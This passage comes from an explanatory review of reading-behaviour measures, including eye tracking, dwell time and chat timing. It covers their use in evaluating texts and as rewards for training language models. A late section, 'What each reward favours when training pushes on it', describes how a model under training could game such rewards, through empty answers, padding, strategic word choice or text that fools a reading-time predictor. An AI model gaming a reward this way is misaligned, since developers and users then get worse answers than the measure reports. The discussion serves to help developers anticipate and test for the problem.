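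Collecting more ratings will not correct a systematic error, such as raters rewarding confident answers regardless of their content. In that case, eye movements could be right where the ratings are wrong. But the same argument could be used to excuse any failure of eye movements to match the ratings, so deciding which is right requires a third measure that depends on neither.

A delayed comprehension test suits texts that are meant to teach. People read the texts and answer questions a week or more later, when a fluent but empty explanation should have lost its advantage. The test needs many questions per text. In Caruso and colleagues' experiment, students' scores on different comprehension tests had an average correlation of only 0.23.

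Task success is a suitable outcome to measure for instructions and practical advice. Colman and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Doherty and O'Brien in which people followed instructions for an online file storage system. Those using a Japanese machine translation took longer to complete the tasks than those using the English original. They also made more and longer fixations, so the eye movements agreed with the completion times. Spanish, French and German machine translations were as usable as the original.

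Experts are needed to find faults that ordinary readers cannot notice, such as a fluent mistranslation or a wrong statement about a drug. They should check the content against a source, without seeing the ratings or the reading data. If they only give an overall impression, they may share the other raters' biases.

The most informative pairs of texts are those in which the reading measure favours one text and the ratings favour the other. An evaluator can collect 100 such pairs and have new readers use both texts in the chosen test, with each person seeing only one text from a pair. If the text favoured by the reading measure does better in at least 61 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the measure has detected something that the ratings missed. If the text favoured by the ratings does better in at least 61, the result counts against the reading measure. A result near 50 favours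 neither, and the evaluator should then keep the cheaper measure.

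## Using time on a page when there is no eye tracker

Dwell time is the easiest reading measure to collect, because a website can log how long every visitor keeps a page open. Ratings are much scarcer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a chat assistant for software developers whose users rated only about 200 of its responses, or 0.6%. But a long dwell time can have any of the same causes as a long look, and the visitor may not have been reading at all.

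### What the clock includes

Suppose someone clicks on a search result, and the page takes 3 seconds to load. They read for 25 seconds, spend 60 seconds answering an email in another tab, and come back to read for another 12 seconds. Then they follow a link to a second page, stay there for 50 seconds, return to the search engine and spend 5 seconds typing a new query. The dwell time for this visit depends on which of these intervals the definition includes.

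| Method | What it counts | Dwell time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Server | From the click to the next query or click on the search engine | 155 |
| Browser | From the click until the person leaves the page | 100 |
| Trail | The browser time, plus the time on pages reached through links | 150 |
| Browser, visible time only | Time after loading with the tab in view | 37 |

Even the 37 seconds include scrolling, hunting for the right paragraph and looking away from the screen.

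A search engine's server can't distinguish time spent reading a page from time spent answering email, and it records no dwell time if the person never returns to the search results. A script in the browser can stop timing when the tab is hidden, but it keeps counting if someone leaves the room with the page open. Some websites therefore stop timing after a period without scrolling, typing or mouse movement. That period has to be longer than it takes to read one screenful, or the script will stop timing careful readers, who may not touch anything while they read.

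In *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (2014), Kim, Hassan and colleagues compared the first three methods on clicks from Bing users. Assessors who could not see the times judged from the query and the page whether each click had satisfied the searcher. They judged 83% of the clicks satisfying, so the researchers discarded most of those to leave 1,602 of each kind, then trained a program to tell the two kinds apart.

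| Method | Satisfying clicks, average (s) | Other clicks, average (s) | Accuracy of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 265 | 179 | 56.8% |
| Browser | 72 | 68 | 50.9% |
| Trail | 287 | 155 | 60.1% |
| All three | – | – | 67.2% |

Server times were three to four times as long as browser times for satisfying clicks. Browser time was the better estimate of time on the page, but browser time alone predicted satisfaction hardly better than guessing. Kim and colleagues suggest that people often follow links from a satisfying page, and that server time happens to include some of this later reading. Even trail times overlapped heavily between satisfying and unsatisfying clicks, since the average difference of 132 seconds is less than a fifth of their standard deviation.

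When a page has several items, the time on the page has to be divided among them. This is easier on phones, because the screen shows only a small part of a page at once. Guo and Song (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Viewing Behavior*, studied the information cards, such as news, weather and share prices, that Microsoft's assistant Cortana showed on phones. They weighted the time by how much of a card was visible and how much of the screen it filled. If the weights are multiplied, a fully visible card that fills 60% of the screen for 10 seconds gets 10 × 1 × 0.6 = 6 seconds. A half-visible card that fills the other 40% gets 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 seconds. In an earlier laboratory study, an item's share of time calculated this way correlated at about 0.7 with its share of gaze.

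### From reading the news to everyday work

According to Guo and Song, Morita and Shinoda reported in 1994 that people spent significantly more time on news articles they found interesting. But most early studies looked at a single activity, such as reading news or searching for jobs, so they could not show whether the result held when people switched between activities.

In *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, Kelly and Belkin (2004) gave seven PhD students laptops with logging software and followed them for 14 weeks. The students named their own tasks, which ranged from writing a dissertation to buying a mandolin. Every week they assigned each of a selection of the pages they had viewed to a task and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. They rated 4,845 pages in total.

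Pages stayed on the screen for a geometric mean of about 12 seconds, but times varied enormously. Display time was significantly related to usefulness for only one student, whose average times differed between pages rated 1 and pages rated 6 or 7. Display time differed significantly by task for five of the seven students. In stricter follow-up tests, two pairs of tasks still differed. One student spent longer on news pages than on shopping pages, and another spent longer on news pages than on job advertisements. One student also consistently kept pages open longer than the rest, and another consistently closed them sooner.

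These results do not prove that time and usefulness are unrelated. The study had only seven participants, and they rated most pages as useful (their average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.1), which left few poor pages for comparison. They could also rate a page up to a week after visiting it. But the study does show that a relationship found in one activity can disappear when several activities are mixed. It is sometimes cited as evidence of the opposite. Kim, Hassan and colleagues, in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (2014), credit it with demonstrating a correlation between viewing time and relevance.

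The logging software on the laptops sometimes shut down, so Kelly and Belkin planned to fill the gaps with times from a proxy server, which recorded each page request. For the 2,776 pages that had both times, the correlation between them was 0.013, so they discarded the proxy times, which made up 42% of the data. An evaluator who has two logs of the same visits should check that their times correlate before combining them.

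### The 30-second rule

Search engines commonly counted a click as satisfying if the person stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds. Kim and colleagues trace this rule to a 2005 study by Fox and colleagues, which collected searchers' own ratings through a browser plugin, and give two counterexamples. A searcher who looked up "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult page that the assessors judged unsatisfying. Another, who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan, found a satisfying answer in 19 seconds.

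The researchers instead estimated how long satisfied and dissatisfied visits last for each kind of page and query. This takes far more data than human assessors can label, so they used 91,000 clicks from Bing's logs and assumed that a searcher who rephrased the query after a click had been dissatisfied. They grouped the clicks by the page's topic and reading level and the query's topic and type. For each group, they fitted one curve to the times of satisfied visits and another to the times of dissatisfied ones. The curves crossed at about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderately difficult ones and more than 200 for difficult ones. Visits that lasted longer than this were more likely to be satisfied ones.

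Replacing 30 seconds with 160 would be a mistake. These are server times, which include everything the person did before the next query or click. The curves also come from equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied visits, whereas the assessors found 83% of visits satisfying. At that rate, a visit at the point where the curves cross has an 83% chance of being satisfying. A visit is more likely than not to have failed only if its length is more than about five times as common among dissatisfied visits as among satisfied ones.

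The following illustration shows how the same 40 seconds can point in opposite directions. One page is a long article, and the other is meant to answer a factual question, such as when a museum closes. Each has 1,000 visits, of which 700 satisfied the visitor. **All the figures are illustrative.**

| | Long article | Factual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of satisfied visits that last 35–45 s | 14% | 1% |
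| Share of dissatisfied visits that last 35–45 s | 5% | 9% |
| Satisfied visits of that length | 98 | 7 |
| Dissatisfied visits of that length | 15 | 27 |
| Chance that such a visit was satisfied | 87% | 21% |

The 30-second rule would count a 40-second visit to either page as a success. Someone still on the article page after 40 seconds has probably found something worth reading, because most people who don't want the article leave within a few seconds. But on the page with the closing time, people who find it leave almost at once, so a visitor who stays that long is probably still searching for it.

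Time on a page can depend as much on the reader's task as on the page. In *Can search systems detect users' task difficulty?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2010) found that dwell time on documents and the number of content pages viewed per query helped to detect when people were working on difficult tasks. If one page's visitors tend to have harder tasks than another's, the times on the two pages may differ even when the pages are equally good.

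### How much the time adds

Kim and colleagues tested their curves on the same number of judged clicks as the comparison of logging methods used, and again half of the clicks were satisfying.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dwell time | 56.8% |
| Dwell time and the curves | 70.0% |
| Query and page, without dwell time | 73.7% |
| Query and page, with dwell time | 74.2% |
| Query and page, with the curves | 80.9% |

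When the program already had the topics, the type of query and the reading level, raw dwell time added half a percentage point, which was not significant. The curves added seven points, but some of that gain may not come from the visitors' behaviour. The program chose a curve for each new click using the page's length and HTML tags, which the baseline did not have. Several of the new features describe only the curves, so they can be calculated without knowing how long the person stayed. A fairer baseline would have included the length and the tags.

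The labels may also put dwell time at a disadvantage. The assessors judged clicks using the query and the page, the same information the baseline used. They could not know whether a particular searcher had already read the page or wanted something else.

### Correcting for length, content and person

The obvious way to correct viewing time for length is to divide the time by the length. In Cortana, larger cards had longer viewing times, and card size explained 47% of the variation in average time. Guo and Song therefore tried dividing each card's time by its area in pixels.

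The researchers tested the result in an experiment with 1.3 million users. Half saw cards ranked by one system, and half saw cards ranked by another that was known to be better. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of users from both halves and counted how often each measure favoured the better system. Guessing would pick the better system 50% of the time.

| A card counts as satisfying if the user | 1,000 users from each half | 10,000 users from each half |
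|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it and stayed at least 30 s | 61% | 82% |
| Viewed it for more than 30 s | 68% | 93% |
| Had a time per pixel above the 25th percentile | 56% | 68% |
| Had a time per pixel above the mean | 49% | 45% |
| Met the first or the third condition | 68% | 94% |

Dividing viewing time by size made it a worse measure. With the threshold at the 75th percentile and 100,000 users from each half, time per pixel failed to pick the better system 74% of the time. A larger sample therefore made the wrong result more likely. Time per pixel was useful only when the threshold was low and it was combined with clicks.

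Adjusting for content type worked much better. The researchers set the threshold for each type of card from how long people viewed it before a click that led to a satisfying visit. Per pixel, the threshold for weather cards was 17% of the one for news, and the threshold for share prices was 1%. With separate thresholds, the combined measure needed about 15,000 users from each half to score the better system higher every time, compared with 50,000 when all types shared one threshold. Adjusting for a card's position on the page reduced the 50,000 to 20,000. The test shows that a measure can tell two systems apart on average, but not that a particular user who looked at a card for long enough was satisfied.

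Yi and colleagues, who worked on recommending articles at Yahoo, published a more general correction in 2014. It compares the logarithm of each time with the average for the same type of content:

adjusted time = (log of dwell time − average log for that type) / standard deviation for that type

Suppose the typical visit lasts 60 seconds for long articles and 12 seconds for factual answers, and that one standard deviation corresponds to a doubling of the time for both. A 40-second visit then scores −0.6 on the article and +1.7 on the factual answer. The scores correctly show that 40 seconds is short for one and long for the other. But a recommender that treats high scores as a sign of interest would rank the factual answer higher, even though only 21% of such visits satisfied the reader in the illustration above. The correction puts the times on a common scale, but ratings or some other sign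 of success are still needed for each type of content to tell whether a long stay is good or bad.

Evaluators can correct for differences between readers as they do with reading times, by comparing each visit with the same person's other visits, but many logs have too few visits per person. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,589 rated searches from about 5,400 users of a search engine, or 1.2 per user. With so few searches per user, an evaluator cannot tell whether someone usually reads slowly or was slow only that time. Randomly assigning visitors to two versions of a page avoids this problem, because slow readers will be about equally common in both groups.

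### What the clock includes in a chat

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. The time from one question to the next then includes the wait for the first words, a period when the person may be reading text that is still arriving, the rest of the reading, and the time spent thinking of and typing another question.

*Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that one widely used model streams text at an average of about 45 words per second. The fast readers in the German experiment by Hawelka and colleagues read about five words per second. At these speeds, a 300-word answer would arrive in about 7 seconds and take about a minute to read, so readers of long answers soon fall behind the text. With short answers, or when a model works for a long time before it replies, waiting can take up most of the measured interval.

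Waiting and reading times have to be logged separately because they can be related to ratings in opposite ways. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reports that a health-coaching chatbot's responses had an average rating of 4.25 when they took less than 10 seconds to arrive and 3.98 when they took more than 30. The correlation between waiting time and rating was −0.18. Messages rated 4 or 5 were also longer, averaging 2,123 characters compared with 1,275 for those rated 1 or 2, though the overall correlation between length and rating was only 0.07. The extra 850 characters are about 140 words, which take roughly half a minute to read. Better-rated messages could therefore have shorter waits and longer reading times, and these differences would partly cancel out in the total time on the page.

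An evaluator should record when the person sent the question, when the first and last words of the answer appeared, and when the person started typing again. The time from the first word of the answer to the person's next keystroke, minus any time when the tab was hidden, best approximates reading time. It still includes time spent thinking about what to ask next.

### When delivery changes the judgement

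The way an answer arrives can affect its ratings as well as its dwell time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer when a visitor asked a question the same model had already answered, choosing at random between the stored answer and a new one. The median new answer took 4.3 seconds to finish appearing, while the median stored answer took 0.3 seconds.

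Visitors preferred answers they could watch being written. Among 265 texts that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of its non-tied votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. The random draw gave a similar result: replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Voters called replayed answers superficial or incorrect more often, even when the wording was identical. Many of the repeated questions were simple, such as the capital of a country, but the disadvantage was at least as large for long answers.

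In an ordinary chat, an evaluator who measured the time from a question to the user's next message would tend to record both a shorter time and a lower rating when the answer was replayed from a cache. Time and rating would then be correlated even though the text was the same. Evaluators should therefore analyse cached answers separately or stream them at the normal speed.

Slower streaming made people less likely to continue a conversation, but it did not increase the votes an answer received. Each doubling of the time for the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 22%. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency in 4.4 million replies from everyday use of ChatGPT. Conversation length therefore partly measures the server's speed.

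### A good answer can end the visit

A long stay on a page is still ambiguous after the waiting time is removed. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked for a live event to attend, using ordinary search filters, a chatbot, or both. Those who had only the chatbot searched for longer and were less satisfied with the search and with the event they chose. They valued that event at an average of $24.97, compared with $27.93 for people with filters and $30.44 for people with both. Some of the people with only the chatbot went back and forth with it for a long time to find something they liked.

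In IFLLM, by contrast, people who wanted to learn about a subject tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred. Even within one kind of conversation, the relationship between time and satisfaction may not be linear. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that when people were seeking information, satisfaction had significant non-linear relationships with both the typical gap between turns and how much the gaps varied. An evaluator should plot satisfaction against time before choosing a threshold or reporting a correlation.

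Answers at the top of a search page cause a similar problem for the 30-second rule. Suppose someone reads an AI-generated summary, clicks on a result below it and stays there for a minute. The rule counts this as a success for the result, but the visit could mean that the summary left something out or that it made the person curious. Wang and colleagues try to distinguish these cases with a language model that is given the query, the summary and the page the person opened. The model first labels each action as a good sign, a bad sign or neither, then predicts the person's rating. It predicted ratings better than the existing methods they compared it with, on data from the search engine and from a laboratory study with 31 people.

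A user's next message can also help to interpret how long they stayed, since someone who rephrases the same question probably did not get an answer. *Reading Between the Lines* estimates satisfaction from the sentiment of users' next messages, which was possible for about 67% of conversations. The rest contained only one user message. Some of those users got what they needed from the first answer and others gave up, and the log may contain only a short stay for both groups.

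To separate them, an evaluator can ask a random sample of these users whether they got what they needed, and check whether the others soon come back with the same question. Few people may reply, and those who do may differ from those who don't, so the evaluator should compare the two groups' dwell times. If the times differ a lot, the replies may not represent the users who didn't reply.

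## Building a reward from reading behaviour

Eye movements and dwell times can be recorded only for answers that somebody has read, but a language model in training keeps writing new answers, and a reward has to score them before anyone reads them. Developers can train a second model to predict reading behaviour from the text, or they can record people reading a fixed set of answers and use the recordings to decide what the language model should learn from those answers.

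### Steering a model by predicted reading time

The clearest test of the first method comes from Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, because they checked the results with real readers. They left the language model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, as it was. A smaller program predicted the first-pass reading time of each possible continuation and used that prediction to change which continuation won:

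total score = log-probability of the text so far + weight × its predicted reading time

Each word's predicted reading time is expressed in standard deviations above or below the average word's, and these values are summed over the text. A negative weight on this sum favours text that people are predicted to read faster, and a weight of zero leaves the language model's output unchanged.

Suppose the weight is −2 and two words could come next. The earlier words add the same amount to both totals, so they can be left out.

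| | Log-probability | Predicted time | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 − 0.4 = −1.4 |
| Second word | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.4 + 0.6 = −0.8 |

The language model gives the first word a probability of 37% and the second 25%, but the second is chosen because people are expected to read it faster. The real system considers eight candidates at a time and keeps the eight best partial texts, so it can still drop a word later if the text that follows it scores poorly.

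The weight sets how much probability can be traded for faster reading. At a weight of −2, a word that people are expected to read one standard deviation faster can outscore a word up to e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. The factor rises to 20 at −3 and 148 at −5.

Säuberli and colleagues generated short stories from six prompts at several weights. Twelve L1 readers of English and twelve highly proficient L2 readers then read stories generated at −2, 0 and +2. In one story, the heroine "had come in second place" at −2, "had always been the bridesmaid, never the bride" at 0, and was "the perpetual bridesmaid, the perpetual runner-up" at +2.

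| First-pass time per word (ms) | L1 readers | L2 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Average at weight 0 | 90.1 | 129.9 |
| Change at −2 | −11.4 | −13.4 |
| Change at +2 | +30.3 | +47.7 |
| Change at −2, allowing for word length and familiarity | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Change at +2, allowing for word length and familiarity | −0.1 | +8.1 |

The steering worked in both directions, but it slowed readers more than it sped them up. The averages must count skipped words as zero, because the researchers ignored fixations shorter than 100 ms. So part of the change may come from readers skipping more or fewer words. Rated difficulty also rose with the weight, and L2 readers found the +2 stories much harder. Interest ratings hardly changed.

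Word length and familiarity (the share of native speakers who know the word) explained the whole effect for L1 readers and all but 8.1 ms of it at +2 for L2 readers. The program had therefore mostly learned to prefer short, well-known words. This is not surprising, since it explained 35.5% of the variation in reading times on new texts, compared with 31.4% for a simple regression on word length and frequency. A developer who wants easier text should first try rewarding short and common words directly, which needs no eye-movement data. The experiment did not compare the two approaches.

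The study also had only six stories at each weight, and the statistical model allowed for differences among readers but not among stories. The direction of the effect is convincing because it fits what is known about word length, but its size could differ for other texts.

Weights beyond ±3 sometimes produced highly repetitive text. At +5, one story joined its words with hyphens, presumably because a very long word has a long predicted reading time. The researchers found the ±3 limit by inspecting the output. A developer using another language model would need to find the limit for that model, since smaller models broke down more easily.

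### Adding predicted gaze to a reward model

Steering treats reading time as the goal. GazeReward, introduced in *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), instead gives a reward model predicted reading measures as an extra input. The reward model still learns from people's stated preferences, so training determines whether a long reading time counts for or against an answer.

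GazeReward uses one of two existing programs to predict reading measures for each piece of a word in the prompt and answer. One program predicts only total reading time, and the other predicts five measures, including go-past time and the number of fixations. A small network converts the predictions into the format the reward model uses to represent text internally. GazeReward then either places the converted predictions before the text's representation or adds them to it, one word piece at a time.

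The researchers tested three reward models on two preference datasets. The last column gives the range across ways of choosing and adding the measures.

| Preferences | Reward model | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy with predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 68.3–71.5% |
| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 68.9–70.2% |
| | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 67.6–71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 57.9–62.4% |
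| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 58.5–62.3% |
| | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 56.0–58.7% |

Every version with predicted gaze beat its text-only baseline, so picking the best version afterwards cannot explain the whole gain. But the paper's headline figures are relative, so the largest gain, from 53.3% to 62.4%, appears as 17% rather than 9.1 percentage points. The text-only models also did little better than guessing on HelpSteer2. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench, the paper reports a 47% improvement for Mistral, from 41.2% to 60.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so nearly half of that improvement only brought the model up to chance.

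The predicted measures contain no information about the people who judged these answers. Another program computed them from the same text that the reward model already had, so for an ideal reward model they would change nothing:

P(A preferred | texts and predicted gaze) = P(A preferred | texts)

A reward model trained on about 6,000 pairs is far from ideal, and several things could help it. The predictors learned from recordings of people reading other texts, so they may supply general information about reading. They also supply word length and frequency in a convenient form. Both predictors build on other language models and may pass on information about the text from those models. The extra inputs and the small network may also make training more stable.

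To tell these explanations apart, a developer can keep everything else the same and replace the predicted times, much as one shuffles real recordings.

| Replacement for the predicted times | What a surviving gain would come from |
|---|---|
| Random numbers with the same average and spread | The extra inputs or more stable training |
| Word length and frequency | Simple properties of the words |
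| Output of the same predictor, trained on something other than eye movements | The other language model's knowledge of the text |

If the gain appears only with the original predictions, knowledge about reading has helped. The GazeReward paper mainly compared its model with a text-only model that had slightly fewer parameters, and this comparison cannot show whether knowledge about reading caused the gain.

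In a follow-up, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) reasoned that readers take in text on both sides of the point they are looking at, so they spread each predicted reading time over neighbouring word pieces, giving less to distant ones. Training determined how far it spread in each direction. When the system placed the gaze inputs in front of the text, average accuracy on OASST1 rose from 68.4% to 74.7% with one model and from 69.2% to 74.8% with the other. When it added them to the text, the gains were only 1.6 and 1.9 points.

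Spreading out the numbers raised accuracy by about 6 points in the first setting, more than the original predictions had added to text alone with the same predictor. The numbers came from the text, so spreading them out cannot add information about the readers. The way a program receives its inputs can evidently have a large effect on its accuracy.

Lee and colleagues also found that GazeReward's accuracy varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. When the gaze inputs came before the text, the standard deviation over six runs was 3.9 points for one model and 4.9 for the other. The original paper's three-run averages would therefore have standard errors of about 2.2 to 2.8 points. The paper reported gains of 3.1 and 3.8 points for this version, much of which could be due to chance. Spreading the times reduced the standard deviation to 1.6 and 1.3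 points, which suggests that it helped partly by preventing bad runs.

### Training on recordings of real readers

Recordings of real readers can contain information that the text does not. Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues made an early attempt to train with such recordings in *The Pupil Becomes the Master* (2024), which used eye-tracking data as feedback in DPO to control the sentiment of a model's text. According to Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, this approach used the data to create the preference pairs. It was closely tied to one task and dataset.

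Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used gaze to decide how strongly a model should distinguish two sentences. They worked with 153 pairs, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical version of a sentence, and recordings of 38 people who had read one version of each. To standard DPO they added this term, which training tries to make small:

extra loss = similarity of the two sentences inside the model × distance between two readings

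The distance compares one person's eye movements on the grammatical sentence with another person's on the ungrammatical one. The loss is large when people read the two sentences very differently but the model represents them as almost the same, and training then pushes the representations apart. Nobody has to decide whether a long look is good or bad, because a distance has no sign and the grammar labels already show which sentence is better.

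The researchers then asked the model to classify new sentences as grammatical or not, without any gaze data.

| Version | Accuracy, sentences like those in training | Accuracy, other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO, text only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the extra term but no gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| DPO with gaze averaged over readers | 79.8% | 78.2% |

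About half of the advantage over text-only DPO came from pushing the two sentences apart, which needs no eye movements. Gaze added another 4 to 6 points. Much of the distance between two readings must reflect differences between the two people, but averaging over readers removes most of those differences and kept most of the gain. The experiment lacks a control that swaps the distances among sentence pairs. If the gain remained after the swap, it would come from the typical size of the distances rather than from how people read particular sentences. Even if the gain disappeared, the experiment would show only better recognition of grammatical errors, not better writing.

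Chang and colleagues used the IFLLM recordings of online workers for a test with whole answers. Their programs predicted which answer each worker preferred, and the team trained eight language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on these predictions instead of the workers' own choices. Each model first learned to imitate all the collected answers (supervised training) and was then trained on the predicted preferences with a form of DPO.

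To measure the effect, GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from before and after the DPO step from 1 to 10, using 300 questions per model.

| Source of the preferences | Average gain over supervised training |
|---|---|
| Mouse and text features | 0.35 |
| Gaze, mouse and text features | 0.19 |
| Text only | 0.12 |
| Gaze and text features | 0.11 |
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 0.075. The gain with mouse data was 0.22 larger than with text alone, or about three standard errors, which is good evidence of a benefit. The gain with both gaze and mouse data was only 0.07 larger than with text alone, which could easily be chance. Adding gaze to the mouse data seems to have made the trained models worse, although it had made the predictions of workers' choices slightly more accurate. A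 reward model's accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how well it will train another model. Chang and colleagues suspect that the program fitted noise in the webcam data, which harmed long answers most.

The comparison in the last row was unequal, so it doesn't show that behaviour is a better training signal than people's stated choices. The predictions from behaviour came with a degree of confidence, and the training method gave more weight to confident ones. The workers had not said how sure they were, so the researchers used standard DPO for their choices. A fairer test would use the same method for both, or ask workers how confident they are.

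Workers checked these results for only one of the eight models, on 30 questions. They scored its answers 0.38 points higher after it was trained on gaze and mouse data, and found no overall improvement after it was trained on text alone. They did not rate the version without gaze data, which had done best.

The method's reward model takes a reader's behaviour as input, so it cannot score a new answer until someone has read it. Every further round of training therefore needs new recordings.

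### What each reward favours when training pushes on it

Most of these experiments trained only lightly on a measure. Chang and colleagues, for example, went through their pairs once. Heavier training can reveal ways of raising a reward that nobody had in mind.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The ideal result of training with that penalty makes the same trade-off as steering:

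new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(weight × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a weaker penalty corresponds to a larger weight. As the weight grows, the original probability matters less and the answers with the highest reward take up more of the total probability. The answers that would score highest on reward alone therefore show what the reward favours.

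A reward for **less total time** favours shorter answers, and an empty answer would score best because it takes no time to read. Before reaching that point, training would tend to remove caveats, examples and evidence, because each adds reading time.

Rewarding **less time per word** favours short, common words, as in the stories generated at −2, but it also favours padding. Suppose an answer has 20 words that take 250 ms each, or 5 seconds in total. Adding five filler words at 150 ms each lowers the average to 230 ms per word but raises the total to 5.75 seconds. Padding can also improve the score used by Säuberli and colleagues. The score sums deviations from an average word, so at a negative weight every extra easy word improves the total. In their experiment, texts tended to have more words at lower weights.

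Rewarding less total reading time can favour a different text than rewarding less time per word. With the reading times that Cekini and colleagues predicted, the first reward would favour the language models' rewrites and the second would favour the human originals.

A reward for **less time than the words predict** subtracts the effect of vocabulary, but a model can still raise it by choosing words with longer expected times. In the earlier illustration, replacing "use" with "utilise" adds 72 ms to the expected time. If readers take only 50 ms longer, the actual time minus the expected time falls by 22 ms, and the model is rewarded for the worse word.

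Rewarding more total reading time favours long answers and answers that put the important point at the end. Rewarding more time per word favours rare words, tangled sentences and mistakes, which all slow readers down.

A reward for **fewer regressions** favours text that never makes readers look back. Readers may not need to look back because the writing is clear, or because its sentences don't depend on each other. In "Lithium leaves the body through the kidneys. Thiazides slow this down", some readers will go back to check what "this" means. Stating what "this" refers to would help them, but deleting the second sentence would also lower the count, and the warning would be lost. A count per text also falls when the text gets shorter, or when readers lose interest and skim.

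If a reward is based on predicted reading behaviour, training can also lead the model to produce texts on which the predictor is wrong. The predictor learned from people reading normal text, so its predictions for a page of hyphenated or repeated words are guesses. Before relying on such a reward, a developer should record people reading the highest-scoring answers and compare their reading times with the predictions.

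### When the sign is wrong or the causes are mixed

If good answers take longer to read, rewarding short reading times will train the model to write worse answers. In GREAT, the researchers expected readers to spend less time per pixel on better texts, but readers spent more. A model trained on that expectation would have learned to prefer the lower-rated texts, and more data would only have made it learn the wrong preference more reliably.

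The sign can also change during training. For a small increase in the weight,

change in average quality ≈ increase in weight × covariance of reward and quality

The covariance between reward and quality is positive when answers with higher rewards tend to be better, and negative when they tend to be worse. The relevant covariance is among the answers the model currently gives to the same question, not among the texts used to validate the measure.

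Suppose the reward is reading time, and interest and difficulty each add seconds to it. Suppose also that interest and difficulty vary independently, and that quality is interest minus difficulty. The covariance of reading time and quality is then the variance of interest minus the variance of difficulty.

| | Standard deviation of interest (s) | Standard deviation of difficulty (s) | Covariance | Correlation of time and quality |
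|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 1 | 4 − 1 = +3 | +0.6 |
| Later in training | 1 | 2 | 1 − 4 = −3 | −0.6 |

Early in training, answers differ mainly in how interesting they are, so rewarding reading time improves them. Later, most answers are about equally interesting and differ mainly in difficulty, so the same reward favours harder answers and makes them worse. This can happen even though the reward had a correlation of 0.6 with quality when the developer tested it.

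The reason people read one answer for longer than another can also depend on the kind of question. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers and always labels the one people read for longer as preferred. In 600 pairs, the question asks for an explanation, and the longer-read answer is better 70% of the time. In the other 400, the question asks for a fact, and the longer-read answer is better only 30% of the time, because people keep reading while they are still searching for the fact.

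The labels are right in 420 + 120 = 540 pairs, or 54%. A model trained on them would get better at explanations but worse at factual questions, where 280 of the 400 labels are wrong, even though 54% looks like a weak but usable signal. Reversing the labels for factual questions would make 420 + 280 = 700 of the 1,000 labels right, but the developer can discover this only by asking people which answers are better for each kind of question.

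The model learns errors that consistently favour one kind of writing. Random errors do less damage because they mostly cancel out over many pairs.

### Four ways to use the signal

A developer can use reading behaviour as the training target, as a feature alongside stated preferences, to estimate confidence in those preferences, or to flag cases for human review. A use needs more evidence when a mistaken signal would do more harm.

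| Use | What decides which answer is better | Evidence needed first | Harm from a mistaken signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct target | The reading measure | Changing the measure improves the outcome people want, including on the trained model's own answers | The model writes worse answers |
| Feature beside stated preferences | A program trained on people's choices | A gain over text alone with new readers and new texts, and better answers after training | The reward model learns a false cue |
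| Weight for confidence | People's choices | Behaviour predicts whether a choice would recur or others would agree | Training neglects some useful pairs |
| Flag for human review | A reviewer | Flagged answers contain more faults than randomly chosen ones | Reviewers waste time |

Reading time is a reasonable direct target only when the goal is ease of reading, as it may be in material for language learners. Even then, the developer needs to test comprehension separately. In the experiment with steered stories, people answered 94% of the questions correctly, but the questions were meant to check attention and could not show whether easier text improved understanding. The developer should also fix the content in advance, for example by requiring the same facts in every version, so that the model cannot make a text easier by leaving things out.

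Reading behaviour is safer as a feature because stated preferences then determine whether it counts for or against a text. The evidence is better for real recordings than for predicted ones, since only real recordings can add information about the reader. The case is currently strongest for mouse movements, which are cheap to collect and improved the trained models in IFLLM more than webcam gaze did. They may work less well where people don't need to scroll.

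To use behaviour as a **weight for confidence**, a developer keeps the person's choice and changes how firmly the model should learn it. Suppose the behaviour suggests that a choice has probability q of being right. Instead of training on it as a certainty, the developer can use

loss = −q × log P − (1 − q) × log(1 − P)

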